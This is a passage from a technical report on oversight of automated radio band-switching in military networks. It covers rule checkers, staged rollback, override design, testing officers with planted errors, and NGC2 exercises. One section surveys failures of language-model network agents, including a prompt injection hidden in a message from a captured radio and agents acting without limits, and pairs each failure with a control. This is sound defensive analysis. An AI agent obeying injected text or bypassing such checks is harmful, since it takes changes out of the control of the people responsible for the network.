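| Move no more than four radios until a test on the new band succeeds | Taking the whole unit to a dead channel | S-band has failed completely and every second counts |
| During radio silence, transmit nothing, including test messages and acknowledgements | Exposing a hidden unit | A missing radio needs help |

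Suppose S-band fails and the software proposes moving all 40 radios to 4.3 GHz at 10 watts. The checker rejects this because aircraft altimeters use that frequency. The software then proposes 4.7 GHz, which is on the assigned list, and the checker approves it on the condition that power stays at or below 5 watts and only four radios move first. The software sends a third proposal that meets both conditions. At 5 milliseconds per check, the three checks take 15 milliseconds, which is too fast for the officer to follow, but the officer's rules still determine the result.

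The third rule's five-minute wait limits the time lost to switching to about 2%, since each move puts the unit out of contact for seven seconds. But it also has the most awkward side effect, because it holds the unit on C-band for five minutes even if that band is jammed too. A better version allows three band changes in any ten minutes. This limits the loss to 21 seconds in 600, or 3.5%, and lets the software try another band immediately. After the third change, the software stops and alerts the officer.

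The checker refuses anything that no rule permits, so a careless set of rules could leave a unit without a usable channel. Before the operation, the officer should work through the likely kinds of jamming and look for a case in which every option fails the check. If the rules permitted only S-band and C-band channels, jamming on both would leave the software with no usable channel to choose, so the rules should also permit HF.

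A unit that has lost contact can't download new rules. One sensible arrangement is to let permissions expire but keep prohibitions in force until someone revokes them, so that a unit with old rules becomes more cautious over time. Permission to use a few basic channels should never expire, or the unit would eventually have to stop transmitting.

### Separating the proposal from the execution

All of this depends on the radios rejecting any change the checker has not approved. The program that proposes a switch should therefore be unable to retune a radio. In the example unit, learning software could propose any channel, but only the checker would hold the credentials that the radios accept.

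The main reason is that people can test a small, fixed checker much more thoroughly than software that learns. Wilkins and colleagues argue that an authority could certify the reasoner and each rule once, and then certify only that each radio interprets the answers correctly. Retraining the learning software may change its error rate, but not the limits. Separation also limits what an enemy can gain by misleading the software. A jammer might trick it into choosing the worst of the permitted channels, but not a forbidden one.

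The protection is weaker if the checker relies on the proposing program for its facts. Wilkins and colleagues built a reasoner with no memory because one that tracked changing conditions might be nearly impossible to verify. The proposing program therefore has to supply every relevant fact with its request. This is a serious weakness for rules about the past, such as the limit on band changes. A faulty program that wrongly reported its last switch as an hour ago would get permission to switch again. The example unit's checker should keep its own clock and its own count of band changes, which would add only a little memory to verify. It should also receive the radios' readings directly.

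A checker can fail too, as Facebook's audit tool did when a bug let through the command that disconnected the company's network. The example unit's radios should also ignore any approval more than a couple of seconds old, so that a delayed order can't take effect after conditions have changed.

### Language-model agents in network operations

Separation matters more now that companies are giving network tasks to agents built on language models, which can read plain-language requests, query the network's tools and draft new settings. The research covers civilian telecoms, data centres and cloud services, so it is only indirect evidence about military radios. Two surveys from 2026 reach similar conclusions about authority.

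*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements from the operator's point of view. The agent's proposals must stay separate from the authority to make changes. Each proposal must be in a form that software can check against rules. Changes must go out in stages, with monitoring and a way to recover. A record must link each request to the evidence, checks, actions and results. In the paper's design, a proposal that fails a check goes back to the agent with the reason, much as the XG reasoner returns its conditions.

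*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) lists failures that these agents introduce. The table applies that list to the example unit and pairs each failure with a check adapted from the safeguards the paper describes.

| Failure | How it could happen in the example unit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The agent mistakes a hill for jamming and proposes a move to C-band | Require readings from radios in several places |
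| Outdated evidence | It uses yesterday's frequency plan | Reject any source without a current date and a known author |
| Unsafe use of tools | It has general access to the controller and changes every router at once | Offer only a few narrow commands, such as "propose a channel" |
| Manipulated prompt | It obeys an instruction hidden in a chat message from a captured radio | Use message text as information and never as authority for a change |
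| Unrestrained execution | It keeps trying channels while the unit stays out of contact | Limit attempts and time, then stop and alert the officer |

Bilal and colleagues call the boundary between proposing and executing a change the "verification wall", and they want nothing to bypass it. They note that a change that passes every check can still do harm if the checker is faulty, its information is out of date, the equipment doesn't carry out the change properly, or the problem involves something the rules don't cover.

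Both surveys found that companies are still cautious. Zhang and colleagues describe Confucius, an agent system that has been in production for two years and supports more than 60 applications. It can run approved procedures, but it verifies and validates a workflow before any step that might change the network. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence that agents can help read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change settings. An army that let a language model retune radios directly would therefore go well beyond what the civilian evidence supports.

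A safer use is in planning, where a person has time to read the result. Zhang and colleagues describe systems in which the model turns a request into constraints and an established controller does the rest. For example, a commander's order to "stay quiet until 0400" could become a draft rule for the checker. But the order could mean no voice calls or no transmissions of any kind, including automatic acknowledgements. Bilal and colleagues propose that the agent must ask before drafting anything if two different changes would both satisfy the instruction but affect the network differently.

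For changes that need approval, they would give the reviewer a standard package instead of a transcript of the agent's conversation. It contains the proposed change, the conditions it assumes, the checks already completed, the plan for introducing it in stages, the triggers for undoing it, and links to the evidence. A signal officer approving next week's frequency plan could use all of this, but an officer with 20 seconds to decide would not have time.

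### Reversal step by step

Some switches will pass every check and still fail. Reversing them limits the damage if the unit has prepared to do so. For the example unit, a move from S-band to C-band could go as follows.

1. Each radio saves its last working settings, including frequency, waveform, power and keys. It saves them only after a successful test, so that it doesn't store the settings of a link that is already failing.
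2. Four radios move to C-band and start a timer.
3. They test the link with the traffic that matters, such as a map update and a call for fire, as well as a short test message.
4. If the test succeeds, the command post confirms the switch and the other 36 radios move, each with its own timer.
5. Any radio that receives no confirmation before its timer runs out goes back to the saved settings.
6. The software records which radios moved, which went back and which are missing.

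The first four radios should be in different places, because four beside the command post would show little about conditions behind the ridge. The designer also has to plan for the period when only part of the unit has changed bands. Bilal and colleagues warn that a network can pass through unsafe states on the way to a correct one, and want the checks to hold at every stage. In the example unit, if the soldier who calls for artillery changes bands before the guns do, both have a working link but they can't reach each other. The command post therefore needs a radio on each band until the change is complete.

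Staging the move lengthens the break from ten seconds to 20: three for detection, seven for the first move, three for the test and seven for the second move. That is still within the 30 seconds the unit can tolerate. If C-band turns out to be jammed, only four radios have to come back instead of 40, so far fewer are at risk of being stranded. The test doesn't show whether the move was necessary, though. If the software has misclassified the effect of a hill as jamming, the first four radios may work perfectly on C-band, and the rest of the unit will follow them unnecessarily.

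Network engineers have used automatic reversal for years. The router maker Juniper provides a command called "commit confirmed", which puts a new configuration into effect on trial. If the engineer doesn't confirm it within ten minutes, the router returns to the previous configuration. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that this restores access when a change has locked the engineer out. An engineer who has lost the connection can't send the confirmation, so the router reverts.

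NETCONF, an internet standard for configuring network devices, includes the same safeguard. The text in *RFC Errata* (RFC Editor, 2013) requires a device to undo a trial change if no confirmation arrives in time. The device also undoes the change as soon as the engineer's session ends, unless the engineer has marked it as persistent. According to *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* (Kent, 2019), a persistent change can be abandoned only by letting the timer expire or sending a cancel command. Radios need persistent changes because every change of band breaks the old connection, so if a lost session triggered reversal, no radio would ever complete a switch.

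Confirmation should not depend on a busy person remembering to do it. In *junos config commit question*, a discussion among network operators, one engineer describes setting the router's limit to five minutes and an egg timer to three, because otherwise the engineer forgets to confirm and the router undoes a good change. The example unit's software should confirm a move itself when the test succeeds, then tell the officer.

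A ten-minute limit would also be far too long for a unit that can tolerate a 30-second break. The four radios need ten seconds to move and test, so a 15-second timer leaves a five-second margin. If the test fails, the break lasts 25 seconds, with three for detection, 15 on the timer and seven to return. The radios may return to a jammed channel, but they will all be on the same one.

The timer can also strand radios. With the 99% reliability assumed earlier, a single confirmation has the same one-in-three chance of missing at least one of the 40 radios, and any radio it missed would go back to S-band without the others. A better rule is to count any message from the command post on the new channel as confirmation. A radio would then go back only if it had received none, probably because C-band doesn't work where it is.

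### An agreed meeting channel

That radio is still stranded, because everyone else has left S-band. No protocol can rule this out, so the unit needs a way to regain contact when a switch goes wrong. For example, any radio that had heard nobody for a minute could tune to an agreed HF frequency for the first 30 seconds of every fifth minute. The command post would listen and call at the same times, and give the current channel to anyone who answered. The Army's SINCGARS radios have long had a similar "cue" frequency, on which someone outside a frequency-hopping net can call it.

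The times matter as much as the frequency, because two radios searching at random could miss each other for a long time. The clocks don't need to be very accurate. One that is off by ten parts per million drifts less than a second a day, so a 30-second window works for weeks without correction.

A stranded radio would wait an average of about two and a half minutes for the next window, instead of the ten minutes assumed earlier for finding a stranded radio. Moving the whole unit would then lose 340 radio-seconds instead of 520. The software could also act on weaker evidence, because switching immediately would be better than waiting a minute for certainty if the chance of jamming were above about 22%, down from 30%.

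An enemy who discovered the meeting channel could jam it or wait there for transmissions. The unit can reduce that risk by changing the channel's frequency during the day, following a list stored in every radio. During radio silence, lost radios should listen at the agreed times without calling, and the command post should call only if the commander approves.

### Designing an override

Timers handle the failures that software can recognise. The officer needs an override for the rest, such as when a change works perfectly but interferes with a neighbouring unit. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research that identifies four things an overseer needs. Overseers must have the right intentions and be in control of their own actions, which fatigue can undermine. They must also know what an intervention will do and have the power to carry it out,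 both of which depend partly on the designer.

A button marked "stop" doesn't meet the first of these design requirements, because it could mean leaving every radio on its current band, returning to the old band, or handing the network over to manual control. An officer whose map has just frozen has no time to work out which. The example unit could have a single control called "hold", which always makes the software settle any switch already under way and start no more until the officer releases it. The screen would then show the network's state, for instance "Automatic switching off. 38 radios on C-band, 2 missing."

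If a stop took effect instantly during a band switch, with 20 radios on each band, 400 of the unit's 780 pairs of radios could no longer reach each other directly. That is worse than leaving every radio on either band. To avoid this, the software can send the moved radios back if the test on the new band hasn't succeeded yet, and move the rest if it has.

The officer will seldom press the button in time to interrupt a move. Noticing and understanding an alert takes about 20 seconds in the earlier example, and a staged move ends 17 seconds after it begins. The button is mostly useful for preventing the next bad move, so it should stay on until the officer releases it, with an occasional reminder that it is on. If it expired on its own, an officer who had turned off faulty software might find the software running again in the middle of a fight.

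Overrides can also send a unit back to a jammed channel. Suppose the software correctly moves a unit from jammed S-band to C-band. The map then loads slowly, and the officer blames the switch and orders everyone back to S-band. The order travels over a working link, so nearly every radio switches. Once they are on S-band, the jamming blocks any order to leave. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce errors, especially when the overseer's controls are inadequate.

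The same timer can protect against this mistake. If radios that return on the officer's order receive nothing within 15 seconds, they go back to C-band, and the unit loses 22 seconds instead of having to re-establish contact through the meeting channel. Before the officer confirms, the screen should also show the latest S-band reading and its age, which requires a receiver on that band. The software should warn the officer but still allow the return, because its reading may be wrong.

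Limits that protect other people should apply to officers as well as software, because an officer in a hurry can just as easily pick a frequency that aircraft altimeters use. The system should check the choices of both against the same restricted list. If the commander wants a way to bypass this check in emergencies, the system should record each use.

The override also has to reach the radios when the network is down. Facebook's engineers lost their remote access when their network went down. The example unit could send the hold order as a short HF text, and each radio could have a physical switch that takes it off automatic control. A soldier who used the switch would need to know that the radio would no longer follow the unit to a new band.

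Every extra path gives the enemy something to attack. Ditz and colleagues analyse oversight with a standard list of security threats that includes forged identities, altered data and blocked service. In the example unit, an enemy with a captured HF set could send a false hold order and then jam S-band, and the radios would stay on the jammed band. The order should therefore carry proof of who sent it. The hold should also stop every automatic switch except the move to the meeting channel, so that a unit held by a false order still has a way to regain contact.

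## Testing whether the oversight works

A signal officer can have a good display, sensible limits and a hold button and still let a bad radio or network change through. A unit can find out whether this happens only by testing the officer and the software together, and most tests of military networks measure something else. For example, *'Radio Rodeo' leverages C5ISR Center expertise, facilities to improve NGC2 tech* (Feeney, 2026) describes laboratory and field challenges in March and April 2026 that tested how well vehicle radios resisted electronic attack. A radio can pass that kind of test without supervision, so the result doesn't show whether an officer would catch a bad change.

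Suppose the example unit's software correctly moves all 40 radios to C-band every time S-band fails in a test. The network passes, but the test doesn't show whether the officer would have approved a move to a dead channel just as readily, because the software never proposed one. To test the officer's supervision, testers have to plant mistakes in the software's proposals.

### What to measure

| Measure | How testers get it | What a bad score may mean |
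|---|---|---|
| Share of planted bad recommendations caught | Insert known errors and count the ones the officer stops | The approval step gives little protection |
| Share of good recommendations rejected | Count refusals of recommendations that testers know are sound | The officer distrusts the software or is guessing |
| Seconds to override | Time from the error's first appearance on the screen to the officer's order | The alert is easy to miss or the control is confusing |
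| Seconds to recover | Time from that order until the last radio is back in contact | Reversal strands radios |
| Awareness of the network | Stop without warning and ask about its current state | The officer has lost track and is following the software |

The first two measures only make sense together, since an officer who refuses everything catches every error. They are also *c* and *r* in the approval test, so a trial replaces two of that test's invented figures with measured ones.

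Testers can easily get the override time wrong by leaving out errors the officer never noticed. If an officer stops six errors in 15 seconds each and never notices four others, the average recorded time is 15 seconds, which looks excellent. Testers should count the four missed errors as failures and report the slowest times as well as the average.

To test awareness, researchers who study pilots often freeze the simulator, blank the displays and ask what is going on. An officer might have to say which band the unit is on, why it last moved and which radios are out of contact. The questions must come without warning, or the officer will memorise the answers. Nobody can freeze a live exercise, so the tester has to ask over the intercom instead. The officer can then look at the screen for the answer, so the tester also has to time the reply.

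### How many errors to plant

If an officer catches every planted error, the number planted determines how much that proves. Suppose the officer's true miss rate is *m*. The chance of catching *n* independent errors in a row is:

chance of no misses = (1 − m)ⁿ

An officer who misses 5% of the AI's errors has just under a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row. If an officer catches all 59 errors in a test, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. To be as confident that it is below 1%, they need the officer to catch all of 299 errors. If the officer misses even a few, the test needs many more errors to support the same conclusion.

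| Misses during the test | Errors needed to show a miss rate under 5% | Errors needed to show a miss rate under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Most officers probably won't come near these scores. The West Point cadets, who did well, still switched to a wrong answer in roughly 8% of the cases where the algorithm was wrong. A unit whose officer catches about half the errors needs an estimate of the catch rate instead. If the officer catches 20 of 40, the true rate could be from about 34% to 66%. Narrowing that range to 5 points either way takes about 385 errors.

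The errors also have to be varied. An officer who spots 59 cases where the software mistook the effect of a hill for jamming may still miss an error caused by an outdated map. Testing one officer on 59 errors gives little evidence of how well the officer on the next shift would do.

Planted errors should also be rare, because an officer who sees one every few minutes will start checking everything. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, a test with 59 errors needs nearly 2,000 recommendations, which take more than 16 hours to review at 30 seconds each. A test with 299 errors takes 83 hours. Raising the share of errors to 10% cuts the 59-error test to about five hours, but it also makes the officer more suspicious, so the result overstates how well the officer normally catches errors.

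Testing the software's limits takes far less time than testing the people who oversee it. The XG policy reasoner took about 5 milliseconds per request on a laptop, so a similar checker could test 299 forbidden settings in about 1.5 seconds. A unit can therefore require much stronger evidence about the software's limits than about its people, which is another reason to rely on limits wherever someone can write them.

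### Why an ordinary exercise supplies too few

During the Ivy Mass exercise, soldiers across a division sent hundreds of reports of overcoming interference. If switching software had made 300 recommendations and 3% were wrong, nine errors would have been spread among many operators. Testers might not have known which recommendations were wrong, because they too can mistake signal loss caused by a ridge for jamming. If they plant an error, they know the right answer beforehand.

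Realistic jamming is also hard to arrange. Units need clearance from local and federal agencies so that they don't disrupt civilian systems, and US rules kept real GPS jamming out of Ivy Mass. The C5ISR Center's alternative is the real-time network effects emulator, a small box that soldiers plug into a vehicle's communications cabling. According to Feeney, it imitates the effects of jamming without transmitting anything, and testers can repeat the same conditions as often as they like. Ivy Mass was its first use at scale. The emulator currently imitates the loss of satellite and 4G or 5G links, so the example unit would need a version for S-band and C-band.

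Another limitation of an emulator in the cable is that it blocks messages without transmitting any radio energy. A receiver listening for a jammer would presumably find a quiet channel, and software that uses the receiver would diagnose a broken radio instead of jamming. To test the diagnosis, testers could record the radios' readings during real jamming and replay them into the software, which would also give every officer the same attack. But a recorded jammer can't react. If the software switches to C-band, the recording still shows jamming on S-band, while a real enemy might follow. Testing against an enemy that follows requires a simulated one, and the results depend on how realistic that simulation is.

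The Army's large simulations are not yet much help in testing oversight. DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* explains that in July 2026, simulated units put a realistic load on the network by supplying the message traffic of neighbouring divisions. Lt. Col. Charles Timm, who led the simulation team, hoped to add a fuller model of non-kinetic effects by the next experiment. According to UA.News' *US Army to launch NGC combat simulation system in July*, Lt. Gen. Edmond Brown, a senior training commander, said existing simulations can't fully replicate electronic warfare and leave staff to assess it by hand. A laboratory could probably model 40 radios and a few jammers now, because that is a much smaller job than modelling a division.

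### A one-day trial

The example unit could compare approval, veto and pre-authorised action in a day, using its own signal officer and two borrowed from neighbouring units. All the numbers in this design are invented. Each officer completes three one-hour runs on a simulator of the same 40-radio network, one at each level of authority. One officer starts with approval, another with the veto and the third with pre-authorised action, so that practice and tiredness don't favour any one level.

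Every run uses the same jamming script. The testers shuffle the events and move them to different radios each time, so that nobody recognises an attack from the hour before. The script contains:

- four sudden failures of the whole S-band network
- a band that slowly gets worse, and a jammer that pauses
- partial jamming of the kind that soldiers at Ivy Mass mistook for faulty equipment
- ten recommendations that arrive together
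- a map that stops updating while the software reports a healthy link

The software makes 30 recommendations an hour, and three are wrong. One treats signal loss caused by a hill as jamming, one returns the unit to S-band when the jammer has only paused, and one picks a C-band channel that the enemy is already jamming. All three would pass the rule checker, so only the officer can stop them. Twice an hour the screen goes blank and the officer answers three questions. At each level of authority, the three officers together see 90 recommendations, nine of them wrong, and answer 18 questions.

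| Authority | Pass mark for speed | Pass mark for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A decision within the time budget on 81 of 90 recommendations | Stops at least 5 of 9 errors and refuses no more than 4 of 81 good recommendations |
| Veto | The officer opens 81 of 90 recommendations before the window closes | Stops at least 5 of 9 errors before any radio moves |
| Pre-authorised action | Contact returns within 30 seconds after 11 of 12 sudden failures | Undoes at least 5 of 9 wrong switches within two minutes |

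All three also require at least 15 correct answers to 18 questions about the state of the network. The veto's pass mark for speed is meant to catch veto windows that close before anyone has read them.

Testers should score each kind of switch separately. Approval will almost certainly fail on sudden failures, because detection and a staged move leave the officer only ten seconds to decide. Returning to S-band is different because C-band still works. On the figures used earlier for a return, approval pays if:

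c > (30 + 96r) / 232

An officer who refuses 5% of good returns needs to catch only about 15% of the bad ones, while one who refuses half the good returns needs to catch 34%. A commander could set the pass mark based on the share of good returns an officer refuses, instead of using five out of nine.

One day of testing can rule out an arrangement that plainly fails, but it can't show which of two reasonable ones is better. Officers who catch half of all errors on average would catch at least five out of nine only half the time. Even officers who catch all nine could have a true miss rate as high as 28%. Seven such days would give 63 errors, enough to meet the 5% standard if the officers missed none. The officers are also rested and expecting tricks, so they probably score better than they would at the end of a night shift.

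In the afternoon the unit tests the real radios. Each band change sends an order to 40 radios, so eight changes produce 320 orders. If every radio follows every order, that is good evidence that a radio misses fewer than 1% of its orders, provided the misses are independent. A ridge can make a whole group miss an order together, so some of the changes should happen while a group is behind one.

### An hour with the software off

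For the last hour, testers turn off the software without telling the soldiers, and the emulator cuts S-band. The unit has to notice, follow its PACE plan and move to C-band by hand. Then C-band fails too, and the unit falls back on HF and finally sends a runner. Testers record how long the unit takes to get 38 of the 40 radios onto each network, and whether the officer can name the missing two.

A sensible pass mark is that the unit takes no more than 25% longer than it did before it had the software, so it has to time itself before the software arrives. The soldiers should also have used the software for some months before the test, or the hour-long test can't show whether they have lost skill.

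Published measurements of how quickly soldiers lose radio skills are hard to find, so the best comparison comes from airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

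After a year of automated switching, a soldier may likewise remember how to retune a radio, while the officer may struggle to work out who is missing and which link to try next. The comparison is limited because there were only 16 pilots and they had first learned to fly by hand. A new signal officer who has always had the software has no manual skill to retain. The Patriot crews, who lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft, are a closer military example.

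The hour should include some tactical work as well as radio checks. A summary of Breaking Defense's reporting from the Mojave describes units that have to fight using static-filled voice calls or short texts once they drop to backup links. A unit could move all 40 radios to HF quickly and still be unable to run an attack over those links.

### What tests of NGC2 have shown

The Army has tested NGC2 repeatedly, and the results are mostly about the network. GAO summarises the Army's own evaluation of an event in January and February 2026, part of a monthly series called Ivy Sting. The evaluators found the transport layer resilient and effective, though the event had not fully stressed it. They left the testing of degraded connections and of weaknesses against emerging threats for later.

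The 4th Infantry Division faced more of that stress at Ivy Mass in the spring, when it used all four layers across two brigades, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (2026). Breaking Defense counted a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams working against the division. The exercise also produced the clearest public evidence about operators, when soldiers under partial jamming tried to repair equipment that was working.

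Automatic rerouting can also hide network failures from testers. Briefly's *The US Army jammed its new command-and-control tech*, a repost of a Business Insider story, reports that NGC2 was hard to stress during an exercise at Fort Carson because it would "heal itself" by rerouting traffic. The Army had to disable some features to test it properly. Rerouting helps keep the network running, but an operator who never sees a failure gets no practice at handling one. The runs with features disabled could have shown how soldiers cope without the automation, but the Army has not published those results.

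The final test of the NGC2 prototype was a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026. About 10,000 people took part, and afterwards Army leaders declared the system "ready to scale" (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called it "functional but not optimized" and said the division would spend the next year refining how it fights with the system.

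Accounts of how reliable the connections were differ. In AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026), Joseph Welch, the official in charge of buying the system, said that connectivity stayed strong under persistent attack through more than 2,000 fire missions. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), by a reporter who spent four days on site, says soldiers described overheating hardware and "semi-frequent connectivity issues". Both accounts can be true if the network as a whole kept working while individual radios dropped out, but oversight has to find the soldiers whose radios failed. Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that hills, interference and competition for frequencies broke drone links, and that soldiers had to restore the connections themselves.

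None of these accounts gives the number of automatic switches, how many were wrong, how many an operator noticed or reversed, how long an override took, or which switches needed approval. The Army may have some of these figures. More than 100 assessors collected data at Fort Irwin, although they had more than 90 technologies to cover, and the C5ISR team at Ivy Mass recorded what soldiers tried and how well it worked. But in DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, an officer said the aim in July was to evaluate "how quickly data moves across the network" and how that helps commanders. That measure doesn't test oversight, because a system can do very well on it even if the operator approves everything.

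There is little time to fill the gap, because I Corps hopes to have NGC2 across its units by the end of September 2027, according to Ceder.

### What the buying rules require

The gap may exist partly because nobody is required to fill it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software quickly. In the pathway's planning phase, a programme office has to write documents that include strategies for testing, cybersecurity and long-term support. Lugo and Davis took an invented AI targeting system through that phase, along with an ordinary flight-planning program for comparison. At each point they checked whether the rules gave the office explicit, partial or no guidance.

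Testing was the only one of five areas rated "explicit" for the AI system, while human oversight was rated "partial". The Pentagon has published many principles on accountability and on people's ability to disengage a system, but the pathway requires no document dedicated to human oversight and has no fixed review to check that an operator can override the software in practice. An office could follow every step and reach development without having written down how a person would supervise the system. For the flight planner, the ordinary documents were enough, because a user can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather.

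The finding covers only paperwork, and real programmes may do better than the rules demand. A single analyst did the rating, the case was notional, and the study stopped at the end of planning. The finding also applies only partly to NGC2. GAO says the Army uses this pathway for the data, application and infrastructure layers but buys hardware through other routes, so the radios in the transport layer may come under different rules.

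Lugo and Davis propose a separate track for AI within the pathway, with mandatory content on human oversight and a review to check it. It would be more useful to put the measures of supervision, with planted errors and pass marks, into the test strategy that every programme on the pathway already has to write, because a new document could easily become another form to fill in. The strategy should also specify when to repeat the test, because Lugo and Davis warn that offices may treat a changed model as an ordinary software update.

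The Army can still add this kind of requirement to NGC2. It has revised one of the main requirement documents twice since May 2024, partly to include lessons from tests, and the detailed documents for the transport layer were still in development when GAO reported in August. The most useful addition might be a requirement that vendors let testers insert a false recommendation that looks exactly like a real one to the operator. Without that feature, a unit could not run the trial on the software it will use in combat.
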